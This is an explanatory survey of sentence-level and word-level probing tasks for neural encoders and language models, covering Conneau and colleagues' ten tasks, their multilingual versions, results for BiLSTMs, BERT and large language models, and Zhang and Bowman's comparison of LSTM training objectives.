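Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE*, rebuilt nine of the tasks from Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with the same numbers of sentences. They dropped TopConst because encyclopaedia articles had too little variety in sentence structure. For TreeDepth they used dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, because the programs that produce them are faster and available for more languages. They also used a simpler sampling method, taking equal numbers of trees of each depth within each length band. Arabic Wikipedia was too small to supply all the tasks.

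Ravishankar and colleagues also tested six English encoders, all trained on natural language inference, using both the original sentences and their own. The results were similar, with small differences for WC and TreeDepth. This suggests that taking sentences from novels does not distort the tasks much, at least for comparing encoders trained this way.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska made further changes in their Polish version. According to *SCWAD probing data*, the release page from their institute, IPI PAN, the word-content task has 750 words and each task has 75,000 training sentences. Eger and colleagues report that the Polish version leaves out BShift because word order may matter less in Polish, where word endings carry much of the grammatical information. Swapping two words in such a language often still leaves an acceptable sentence, so the label would mean something different.

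Eger and colleagues adapted some of the tasks to Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They had far less data, about 10,000 sentences for most tasks, and reduced the word-content task from 1,000 words to 30. They left out SubjNum in Georgian because their source lacked the necessary grammatical information. The Polish study had found that English and Polish results mostly agreed, but in this study encoders' English results mostly had little or no correlation with their results in the other three languages. With only seven encoders and such different datasets, it's hard to say how much of this disagreement is due to the languages themselves.

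Shatte, Kasthuriarachchy and Chetty (2021) published a dataset of tweets for several of the tasks, including SOMO, for which they also replaced one noun or verb.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the tasks mostly to study large language models, not to choose between sentence encoders. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, from February 2026, trains linear probes on every layer of six language models to find where each kind of information is easiest to read. It cites two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, that did the same. It divides the tasks into only two groups, surface and higher-order, and describes SentLen as having three classes instead of six, so its SentLen scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

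In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used SentLen, TreeDepth, TopConst and CoordInv in English, French and Chinese. They ran MLP probes before and after setting to zero the roughly 1% of a model's weights that mattered most across languages. Accuracy fell on all four tasks in all three languages, with the largest drops on TopConst and CoordInv. They conclude that these weights support more than surface information about words.

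That may be right, but the damage was so severe that the probes add little. In one of the models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Almost any language test would probably have given a worse result after that.

The age of the data may be a problem for probing large language models, because their training text may include the novels the sentences came from. Conneau and colleagues left the probing sentences out when they trained their skip-thought encoder on the Toronto Book Corpus, but researchers probing someone else's model usually can't do this. A model trained on the same novels may detect a replaced word or a swapped clause partly because it has memorised the original sentence. This would affect SOMO, CoordInv and BShift more than the other seven tasks, whose sentences are unaltered.

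## What did the ten tasks show about sentence encoders?

Conneau and colleagues ran the ten tasks on 24 encoders and found that an encoder's architecture mattered about as much as its training. Some of the highest scores came from untrained networks. The encoders with the best probing scores were often not the most useful.

### The 24 encoders

The three architectures were BiLSTM-last, BiLSTM-max and a gated convolutional network. The two BiLSTMs each had two layers of 512 units and differed only in how they reduced the hidden states to one vector. The convolutional network had eight layers, with filters that covered three positions in the sentence at a time, and ended with max pooling.

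Each architecture came in eight versions, one untrained and seven trained on different tasks:

- autoencoding
- translation into French, German or Finnish, which makes three versions
- parsing, in which the decoder writes out the sentence's parse tree
- skip-thought, here predicting only the next sentence
- natural language inference (NLI)

The translation, autoencoding and parsing encoders were all trained on English sentences from the European Parliament proceedings. The skip-thought encoders were trained on 30 million sentences from novels, and the NLI encoders on about a million labelled sentence pairs. A difference between the translation and NLI encoders could therefore come from the training text as well as the training task.

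All 24 encoders used the same published fastText vectors, which have 300 numbers per word and stayed fixed during training. An "untrained" encoder therefore has random weights but meaningful word vectors.

The table gives the accuracies for BiLSTM-max and for a baseline that averages the fastText vectors. The WC scores come from logistic regression and all others from MLP probes.

| Task | Average | Untrained | Autoencoder | French | Parsing | Skip-thought | NLI |
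|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 66.6 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| WC | 91.6 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| BShift | 50.8 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 73.8 | 65.1 |
| TreeDepth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| TopConst | 68.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 86.7 |
| SubjNum | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
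| ObjNum | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| SOMO | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 62.1 |
| CoordInv | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |

Encoders that did similarly well at their training task could still differ a lot on the probing tasks. The three encoders trained on natural language inference (NLI) labelled between 83.5% and 85.3% of sentence pairs correctly, but on the word content task (WC), the convolutional encoder scored 29.2%, BiLSTM-last 47.3% and BiLSTM-max 87.3%.

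### How far do averaged word vectors get?

The average of a sentence's word vectors scored 89.1% on Tense, within two points of the best BiLSTM-max encoder, and did fairly well on SubjNum and ObjNum. Word vectors encode tense and number, so the average can include clues from other words in the sentence.

The score of 68.1% on TopConst is more surprising, since the best baseline without embeddings reached 53.0%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the average reflects the types of words in a sentence. Questions such as "How long before you leave us again?" have a question word and often an auxiliary verb, which narrows down their likely structure.

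The average of word vectors scored at chance on BShift because swapping two words doesn't change an average. Swapping two clauses shouldn't change it either, yet the average scored 54.8% on CoordInv, which is too high to be chance. The intact and inverted sentences may contain slightly different words, which would make 50% too low a baseline for this task.

### Why does an untrained encoder do so well?

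An untrained BiLSTM-max encoder beat the average of fastText word vectors on nine of the ten tasks and came close to it on word content (WC). Much of its success is due to the fastText vectors it takes as input. On Tense, for example, it scored only 0.1 points higher than the average. Its embeddings also have more than the average's 300 dimensions, which gives a probe more features to use.

The random network improves results on tasks that depend on word order, because multiplying each hidden state by the same random weights at every step marks words by their position. Accuracy on BShift rose from 50.8% to 70.6%.

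Pooling also has a large effect. Untrained BiLSTM-last scored 43.8% on WC, less than half of BiLSTM-max's score. A plausible reason is that with last-state pooling, information about a word has to persist through every later step to affect the embedding, whereas max pooling can take values directly from the hidden state at that word.

The result on SOMO is the hardest to explain. A probe must detect whether a program has replaced one noun or verb in a sentence, which seems to require some grasp of meaning. Yet training added essentially nothing to the untrained BiLSTM-max's score of 73.3%, since every trained version except the NLI one scored between 73.2% and 73.6%. No encoder with last-state pooling scored above 55.6%.

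Conneau and colleagues conclude that these encoders can detect odd sentences without ever having been trained on any. Their own check of the errors makes this less impressive. They looked at a set of SOMO sentences of which 48% were intact and 52% altered, and the probe on untrained BiLSTM-max called 83% of them altered. Even if it caught every altered sentence, another 31% of the set must have been intact sentences that it wrongly rejected. That is about two-thirds of all the intact ones. (Its accuracy on this set can't have been above 69%, so the set was probably harder than the full test data.)

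People had the opposite bias on the same sentences. Conneau and colleagues found the human errors reasonable and the model's errors "opaque". For instance, one altered sentence read "I didn't come here to reunite you", where the original had "undermine". The probe correctly flagged it, but people accepted it because nothing is wrong with the sentence. The probe seems to detect the replacement from something other than whether the sentence makes sense. Max pooling keeps extreme values, so an out-of-place word may leave a clearer trace in a max-pooled vector than in an average or a last state.

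### What did training add?

Training the BiLSTM-max encoder to translate into French raised its accuracy most on TopConst, from 71.8% untrained to 81.9%, and by about seven points each on ObjNum and CoordInv. The target language made little difference. TopConst accuracy was 82.2% with German and 82.5% with Finnish, although the French system's BLEU score was almost twice the Finnish system's.

NLI training had the opposite effect.

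Training on natural language inference (NLI) lowered the encoder's score on all ten tasks, by between 1.3 points on TopConst and 11.2 points on SOMO. The translation encoder beat the NLI encoder on every task except WC. NLI may teach an encoder to discard whatever doesn't help in comparing two sentences, but the two encoders were also trained on different text, which could explain the gap.

The autoencoder scored 99.1% on sentence length but only 17.5% on word content, although its decoder needs information about the words to reproduce them. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the embedding stores the words in a form too complex for their MLP to extract. But they scored word content with logistic regression, so the result mainly shows that a linear probe can't extract the words. Similarly, Shi and colleagues had earlier found that an autoencoder reproduced sentences well while a linear probe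 could not distinguish active from passive.

The parsing encoder scored highest on all five tasks labelled by the Stanford Parser, the program whose trees it had learned to reproduce. On ObjNum it reached 95.1%, above the estimated human bound of 86.5%. That bound implies that the parser mislabelled 13.5% of the sentences, but the probe's answers differed from the parser's labels on only 4.9%. The probe must therefore have repeated the parser's error on at least 8.6% of the sentences, which is nearly two-thirds of the parser's mistakes.

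That calculation depends on a rough bound, and other encoders exceeded their bounds too. Even the averaged vectors scored above the 85.0% bound on Tense, so some of the copying must happen in the probe itself. The parsing encoder's 82.1% on BShift is better evidence that it represents sentence structure, because those labels don't come from the parser.

Conneau and colleagues also probed the translation encoders after each pass through the training data. Accuracy on most tasks levelled off early while the translations kept improving. Accuracy stayed flat on SOMO, kept rising on WC and fell on SentLen. Conneau and colleagues suggest that an encoder loses information about superficial features such as length as it learns deeper ones.

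The untrained scores complicate this account. SentLen was 73.3% before training and 80.1% for the finished French encoder, so it must have risen during the first pass before it started to fall. WC must have dropped from 88.8% to below 58.3% and then partly recovered. Overall, translation training made length easier to read and individual words much harder.

### Could a linear probe read the same properties?

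The main results come from MLP probes, but an appendix reports results for the same tasks with logistic regression. The scores are similar, so Conneau and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can recover most of the properties. The word content task (WC) is missing from this comparison because it has no published MLP scores.

| Task | French BiLSTM-max, linear | French BiLSTM-max, MLP | Average, linear | Average, MLP |
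|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 79.3% | 80.1% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| BShift | 71.2% | 73.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| TreeDepth | 45.7% | 51.7% | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| TopConst | 80.5% | 81.9% | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| Tense | 87.8% | 89.5% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| SubjNum | 88.1% | 90.3% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| ObjNum | 86.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| SOMO | 69.9% | 73.2% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| CoordInv | 71.8% | 75.4% | 52.7% | 54.8% |

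The French encoder's results support this conclusion reasonably well. On Tense, the linear probe scores 37.8 points above the majority baseline and the MLP 39.5, so the linear probe achieves 96% of the MLP's improvement. On TreeDepth, where the gap is widest, it achieves 82%. The MLP's advantage is largest on TreeDepth, CoordInv and SOMO, which Conneau and colleagues consider the tasks that need the most subtle knowledge of language.

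For other embeddings, the linear probe does worse than an MLP. With averaged vectors, it scores 11.8 points lower on SentLen. The largest gap is 13.2 points, for the BiLSTM-last parsing encoder on TreeDepth, where the linear probe scores 46.4% and the MLP scores 59.6%.

The choice of probe can also change the apparent effect of training. With a linear probe, the French encoder scores 69.9% on SOMO and the untrained one 73.0%, so translation training seems to do some harm. With an MLP, the two are level. On TreeDepth, translation training adds 2.6 points with a linear probe and 5.5 with an MLP.

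The small gap between the two probes suggests that a linear probe can recover most of what a small MLP can. It doesn't show that the linear probe has found everything, because the MLPs had at most 200 hidden units and a larger one might find more. The MLPs also did worse than logistic regression on WC, so their accuracy is not an upper limit on what a probe can recover.

### Do probing scores predict usefulness?

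Conneau and colleagues also tested the encoders on downstream tasks such as sentiment classification and judging how related two sentences are. NLI training had lowered all ten of BiLSTM-max's probing scores, but it improved ten of the eleven downstream scores they list and left the other unchanged. The NLI encoder beat the French one on eight of the eleven.

On SICK-E, a test of entailment, the encoder that had trained on a similar task scored 84.5% against 79.3%. It also scored higher on film and product reviews, where its training gave it no such advantage. Averaging the fastText vectors gave better results than the French encoder on six of the eleven tasks.

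Conneau and colleagues also correlated probing scores with downstream scores across more than 40 embeddings. WC correlated positively with every downstream task, and they take this to mean that knowing which words are in a sentence is enough to do well on many of those tasks. SOMO and CoordInv had the next most positive correlations. SentLen correlated negatively with most downstream tasks, and TopConst and the two number tasks correlated negatively with several tests of sentiment and similarity.

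They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than raw scores. If d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks and n is the number of encoders, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. As a small example, the eight BiLSTM-max encoders can be ranked by their scores on SICK-R, which measures how well embeddings predict people's ratings of how related two sentences are.

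| Encoder | WC | Rank | SICK-R | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.8 | 1 | 83.3 | 2 |
| NLI | 87.3 | 2 | 87.5 | 1 |
| French | 58.3 | 3.5 | 78.8 | 6 |
| Finnish | 58.3 | 3.5 | 80.3 | 4 |
| German | 56.0 | 5 | 80.0 | 5 |
| Skip-thought | 35.7 | 6 | 82.0 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | 17.5 | 7 | 70.4 | 7 |
| Parsing | 10.3 | 8 | 65.1 | 8 |

The squared rank differences add up to 17.5, so ρ = 1 − 105/504 ≈ 0.79. Removing the autoencoder and the parsing encoder, which come last on both measures, leaves the sum at 17.5 but reduces n from 8 to 6, and ρ falls to 0.5. These two encoders therefore account for much of the correlation. They could be poor at SICK-R because words are hard to recover from their embeddings, or because of something else about their training.

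A different set of encoders can reverse the pattern. Perone, Silveira and Paula ran the ten tasks on a more varied set of 11 embeddings, including averages of several kinds of word vector (*Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, 2018). When Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych calculated the correlations from those results (*Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, 2019), SentLen had the highest average correlation with downstream tasks, at 0.83, and WC the lowest, at 0.04.

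Embedding size may be part of the explanation. The 11 embeddings contained between 300 and 4,800 numbers each, and Eger and colleagues point out that a linear classifier tends to do better with larger embeddings. Size could therefore raise both SentLen and downstream scores. They recommend comparing embeddings of equal size and reporting results for both logistic regression and an MLP.

Even for choosing an encoder, there are alternatives to the probing tasks. *Vec2Sent* (2020) describes measures based on generating text from an embedding. The best of them had an average correlation of 0.69 with 14 downstream tasks, and at least 0.58 with each. Seven of the ten probing tasks had a lower minimum correlation.

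The correlations come from a particular collection of encoders and can't show which information a downstream classifier uses. A more direct test would be to remove the information about individual words from one embedding and measure how much its downstream scores fall.

### What happened with BERT?

BERT, released in 2018, is a transformer that learned mainly by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) ran all ten tasks on each of the 12 layers of BERT's smaller version. For the sentence embedding, they used the vector for a special marker that BERT places before the first word. They also tested a copy of the model with random weights.

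| Task | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Untrained, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% | 90.9% |
| WC | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| BShift | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| TreeDepth | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% | 27.8% |
| TopConst | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| Tense | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% | 61.8% |
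| SubjNum | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% | 63.8% |
| ObjNum | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| SOMO | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% | 49.9% |
| CoordInv | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% | 49.5% |

Jawahar and colleagues describe a hierarchy, with surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The surface tasks do peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap. SubjNum and ObjNum are classed as semantic but peak at layers 6 and 7, before the syntactic task BShift. Accuracy on Tense, another semantic task, barely changes after layer 5. The order therefore depends partly on how Conneau and colleagues sorted their tasks.

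BERT set new records on BShift and CoordInv, but on SOMO and TreeDepth its best layer scored below the untrained BiLSTM-max from 2018. This may be because a single marker's vector is a worse summary for these tasks than the maximum over all words. The lower scores are unlikely to mean that BERT encodes less about language than a random network.

Untrained BERT scored 61.8% on Tense at the last layer, while untrained BiLSTM-max scored 89.2%. BERT's word vectors were random too, whereas the BiLSTM still had its fastText vectors. This supports the view that the tense information in the untrained BiLSTM's sentence vectors came from fastText.

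### Do large language models score higher?

Large language models do not score higher on every task, at least with simple ways of turning their vectors into sentence embeddings. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) used eight of the ten tasks to compare older and newer embeddings. They averaged the vectors of Llama, a large language model, and of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They also tested SBERT and SimCSE, which build on such models to produce sentence embeddings for measuring similarity. The last column repeats the 2018 results.

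| Task | SBERT | SimCSE | RoBERTa average | Llama average | French BiLSTM-max (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 60.4% | 58.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| WC | 66.2% | 60.8% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| TreeDepth | 29.9% | 28.9% | 42.9% | 39.9% | 51.7% |
| TopConst | 63.0% | 56.7% | 75.0% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| Tense | 87.3% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| SubjNum | 78.6% | 81.6% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
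| ObjNum | 76.7% | 78.7% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| CoordInv | 61.4% | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 75.4% |

The Llama average scored lower than the 2018 encoder, which has about four million parameters, on every task except TopConst. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher always used 100 hidden units in their probes, while Conneau and colleagues tuned the number, so the smaller differences mean little. The difference in probes is less likely to explain the 12-point gap on TreeDepth. Averaging may lose information that the individual word vectors still hold.

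SimCSE builds on RoBERTa, yet it scored below the plain RoBERTa average on all eight tasks. NLI training had a similar effect on BiLSTM-max. An embedding needs little information about sentence length or parse-tree depth to place sentences with similar meanings close together, so a low probing score doesn't show that it does this badly.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, trained MLP probes on each layer of five language models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters each, using the last token's vector. Sentence length became harder to recover in the deeper layers. Word content became harder to recover after the first few layers, then often easier again towards the output, perhaps because those layers help predict the next word. Accuracy on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv approached its maximum in the middle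 layers and mostly stayed there. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports a similar pattern with linear probes, so the pattern doesn't depend on the MLP probes' hidden layer.

Cheng and colleagues kept only five of the ten tasks. They dropped Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum because scores were close to the maximum at every layer, which made them suspect that the models were exploiting accidental cues. This fits the 2018 finding that averaged vectors do well on Tense. They also dropped TopConst and TreeDepth, whose results were hard to interpret and whose labels depend on a parser.

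Leaving out a task can change which encoder ranks highest. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also built an encoder, which combines word vectors by following a sentence's parse tree. With RoBERTa vectors, it averaged 81.9% over seven tasks, higher than every older encoder they tested. They left WC out of this average because its 1,000 classes make overfitting likely and because recent models do worse on it than simple baselines. Their encoder scored only 40.9% on WC, and including that score lowers its average to 76.8%, below the 78.0% of InferSent, the BiLSTM-max encoder that Conneau, Kiela and others trained on NLI in 2017.

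## Which training objective gives an LSTM the most syntax?

In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, bidirectional language modelling gave an LSTM slightly more syntax than translation did, and clearly more than skip-thought or autoencoding. They probed the vector at each word rather than a sentence embedding, so their scores cannot be compared with those from Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks. In most later studies of LSTMs, language modelling was also best on average, though by small margins. Translation did better in a 2024 comparison of transformers.

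### Four objectives on the same text

Conneau and colleagues did not train all their encoders on the same text, and none of the encoders was a language model. Zhang and Bowman took all their training text from a 2016 machine translation competition, whose main collection has five million English sentences with German translations. They trained encoders with every objective on one million and on five million of these sentences. For the objectives that need no translations, they added English news discussions for larger sets of 15 and 63 million sentences.

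All the networks had two LSTM layers and produced 1,000 numbers per word at each layer. The translation, skip-thought and autoencoding encoders were BiLSTMs with 500 units in each direction, and each had versions with and without attention. The bidirectional language model combined a forward and a backward model with 500 units each, and a forward-only language model had 1,000 units. The architectures match closely but not exactly, because the two halves of the bidirectional language model were trained separately, while those of a translation encoder were trained together.

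### Tags and supertags

The first probing task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags. For example, in "Soon she was running the office", "soon" is an adverb and "running" is the "-ing" form of a verb.

The second task was supertagging in Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which has 1,327 tags in this dataset. A supertag specifies what a word can combine with and what the result will be. A forward slash means the word combines with something on its right, and a backslash means it combines with something on its left. In the example below, S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and N for a noun.

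1. "The" has the supertag NP/N, so it combines with the noun "office" on its right to make a noun phrase.
2. "Running" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP. It combines with "the office" to make S\NP, which still needs a subject on its left.
3. "Was" takes a phrase of type S\NP on its right and returns another of the same type.
4. "She" is a noun phrase and supplies the subject, which completes the sentence.
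5. "Soon" has the supertag S/S, so it takes a sentence and returns a sentence.

The supertags determine most of the sentence's structure and depend more on context than parts of speech do. In "she was running", "running" is still an "-ing" verb, but its supertag is S\NP because it has no object.

The labelled data for both tasks came from about 50,000 sentences in the *Wall Street Journal*. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, or about 2.3 million weights for supertagging. As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. This was right 89.9% of the time for parts of speech and 71.6% for supertags. An encoder can therefore improve on the baseline by only about ten points in part-of-speech tagging, which makes supertagging the more informative test.

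### How large is the lead?

The table gives the best accuracy for each objective, whichever layer it came from and with or without attention.

| Objective | Tags, 1M sentences | Tags, 5M | Tags, 63M | Supertags, 1M | Supertags, 5M | Supertags, 63M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation | 95.7% | 96.0% | – | 91.4% | 92.2% | – |
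| Skip-thought | 90.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| Language model, forward only | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Autoencoding | 92.4% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 83.2% |

The bidirectional language model trained on one million sentences scored higher than the translation encoder trained on five million, with 96.4% against 96.0% on tags and 92.5% against 92.2% on supertags. It also needed no translations, which is a considerable practical advantage.

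With equal amounts of text, the language model led translation by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Zhang and Bowman list one result per trained encoder, so it is unclear how much a second training run would change these differences. But the language model led at both training sizes, including when they trained the probes on only 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. With 1% of the labels and encoders trained on one million sentences, its lead grew to about two points on both tasks.

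Skip-thought improved the most with more text and was still improving at 63 million sentences, so its rank may depend on the amount of data. As in earlier studies, the autoencoders reproduced their input almost perfectly but did poorly on grammar, and more text did not consistently help.

The forward-only language model scored about eight points lower on supertags than the translation model. When it reaches "running", it has not yet processed "the office", so it can only predict whether the verb has an object. Language modelling therefore beats translation only when a second model reads the sentence backwards.

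### Does the test favour language models?

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the language model may score well in their ranking partly because its training resembles the test. Language models and taggers both make a prediction at every word, while a translation encoder receives its training signal only through the decoder.

Attention lets the decoder use the encoder's vector for each word. In their translation encoders trained on five million sentences, attention raised the second layer's accuracy from 92.9% to 96.0% on tags and from 89.6% to 92.2% on supertags. This fits the idea that a more direct training signal at each word improves accuracy. But in skip-thought encoders trained on the same amount of text, attention lowered the second layer's tagging accuracy from 86.1% to 76.4%. One possible reason is that the words of the next sentence do not correspond to particular words of the current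 one, so attention to individual words is less useful.

A training signal at every word could also be a real reason why language models learn syntax. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" There are two rules that would give this answer:

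- Move the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- Move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb.

The training questions fit both rules. The test used sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on this task and four similar ones. Only language modelling consistently led the networks to learn the rule that follows the sentence's structure. In the walrus example, the statement and its end marker have 11 symbols and the question has 10. The language modelling loss covers all 21, while the loss for translation-style training covers only the 10 in the question. The objection about tagging doesn't apply here because the test doesn't require a label at every word. But the sentences were artificial and the networks were not LSTMs, so the result supports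 the 2018 ranking only indirectly.

### The untrained LSTM

An LSTM with random weights scored 93.8% on tags and 85.4% on supertags, well above the most-frequent-tag baseline. It beat all the autoencoders on both tasks. On supertags it also beat the forward-only language model at every training size, presumably because it reads in both directions. Conneau and colleagues had found similarly strong untrained encoders on sentence-level tasks, but theirs started from trained word vectors, while this LSTM's word vectors were random.

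Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An LSTM with random weights still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, so the hidden state at "running" contains information about "was" and "the". With tens of thousands of labelled sentences, a large probe can learn which tag goes with many such combinations, even if the encoder only mixes the vectors.

If that is right, the untrained encoder should do much worse when the probe has fewer training examples, because most combinations in the test sentences will then be new. The table compares the untrained encoder with the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

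| Labelled data for the probe | Tags: baseline | Tags: untrained | Tags: language model | Supertags: baseline | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder's tagging accuracy fell by 19 points to 74.5%, below the 81.8% baseline, while the language model's fell by only two points. Nearly every trained encoder beat the untrained one, although a skip-thought encoder with attention, trained on one million sentences, reached only 73.2% at its better LSTM layer.

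With 1% of the data, the random word vectors gave a tagging accuracy of about 79% before any LSTM layer. Mixing in the neighbouring words therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, whereas with all the data it had raised accuracy by more than three. This would be expected if the probe has to learn the combinations one by one.

In a second, more direct test, a probe used the hidden state at one word to predict the word a fixed number of places away. In "I love NLP", for instance, it might predict "I" from the vector at "NLP". The candidates were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained LSTM did better than every trained one.

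So the untrained vectors contain the information needed for memorising. The trained encoders keep a worse record of the neighbouring words, so a better record can't explain their higher tagging scores. Training seems to replace some of the detail about particular words with more general features that a probe can learn to use from few examples.

These two results support the memorisation hypothesis but do not prove it. A probe that can recover the neighbouring words might also learn general rules from them, such as that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and it would need examples to learn those rules too. Hewitt and Liang later designed control tasks to measure memorisation itself.

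Other experiments confirm how much neighbouring words can contribute. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model, with its own context-free word vectors on tasks ranging from part of speech to whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A probe that also received the vectors of the two words on each side closed 79% of the gap between the word vectors and the full model. ELMo with random LSTM weights closed less than 30%.

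By the same measure, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM made up more than half of the difference on both tagging tasks when the probe was trained on all the data. The tasks and probes differ too much for a precise comparison. But Tenney and colleagues also found that the random model did much worse when the two words in a grammatical relation were far apart, while the trained model still did well. Learned weights seem to matter most for relations that can't be inferred from neighbouring words.

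### What the layers add

In Zhang and Bowman's encoders, the first LSTM layer was usually better than the second for part-of-speech tagging, as Belinkov and colleagues had found for translation. The exception was the bidirectional language model, which scored about the same at both layers. The untrained LSTM also did better at the first layer, scoring 93.8% there and about 90% at the second. The first layer's advantage therefore need not come from training, and may be a property of stacked LSTMs.

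On supertags, the untrained encoder again did better at its first layer, but some trained encoders did better at their second. For example, the encoder trained on five million sentences to translate with attention scored 91.6% at its first layer and 92.2% at its second.

The word-identity task suggests that the second layer adds information about more distant words. The first layer was better at recovering a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better at recovering words further away. In untrained networks with up to four layers, information about distant words also became relatively stronger towards the top. Higher layers combine vectors that already contain some context, so they cover a wider stretch of the sentence.

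Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, looked for a hierarchy of this kind in networks with four LSTM layers, or the equivalent. An MLP probe used the vector at each word to predict the word's part of speech and the types of the three phrases directly above it in the parse tree. Each network was trained on one of four tasks: parsing, semantic role labelling (finding who did what to whom), translation or language modelling. The table gives each network's best accuracy, with the layer in brackets. Layer 0 is the input.

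| Label | Parsing | Semantic roles | Translation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 99.9% (0) | 90.6% (1) | 92.7% (1) | 93.6% (2) |
| Smallest phrase | 93.8% (3) | 88.9% (2) | 90.9% (3) | 92.3% (2) |
| Second phrase | 82.5% (4) | 75.5% (3) | 77.8% (4) | 78.6% (2) |
| Third phrase | 71.8% (4) | 64.5% (3) | 67.5% (4) | 64.2% (2) |

The parser's 99.9% on part of speech means little, because it received the correct tags as input.

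Blevins and colleagues conclude that deeper layers represent larger phrases. This fits three of the networks well, but the language model did best at layer 2 on all four labels. Its results show only that some context is better than none and that the top layers do worse than the middle ones, perhaps because the top layers specialise in predicting words.

The language model beat translation on every label except the third phrase, where translation led by 3.3 points. This comparison is a poor test of the objectives, as Blevins and colleagues warn, because the networks differed in size and design, and the language model had trained on the same corpus that supplied the probing sentences. Zhang and Bowman cite the difference in training data as a reason for their more controlled study.

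### ELMo and CoVe

The choice between translation and language modelling mattered in practice because researchers were already adding vectors from pretrained LSTMs to other systems. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) released CoVe, the output of a two-layer BiLSTM encoder trained on up to seven million English-German sentence pairs. They chose translation because a model must preserve a sentence's content to translate it, and because translation has more data than most other tasks with human-made labels. Larger translation datasets produced vectors that were more useful for other tasks.

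*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a bidirectional language model trained on about 30 million sentences. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.3% on ELMo's first layer and 93.3% on CoVe's. ELMo was also better at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, with an F1 score of 69.0 against CoVe's 64.7. Always choosing each word's first listed sense scored 65.9, which is higher than CoVe.

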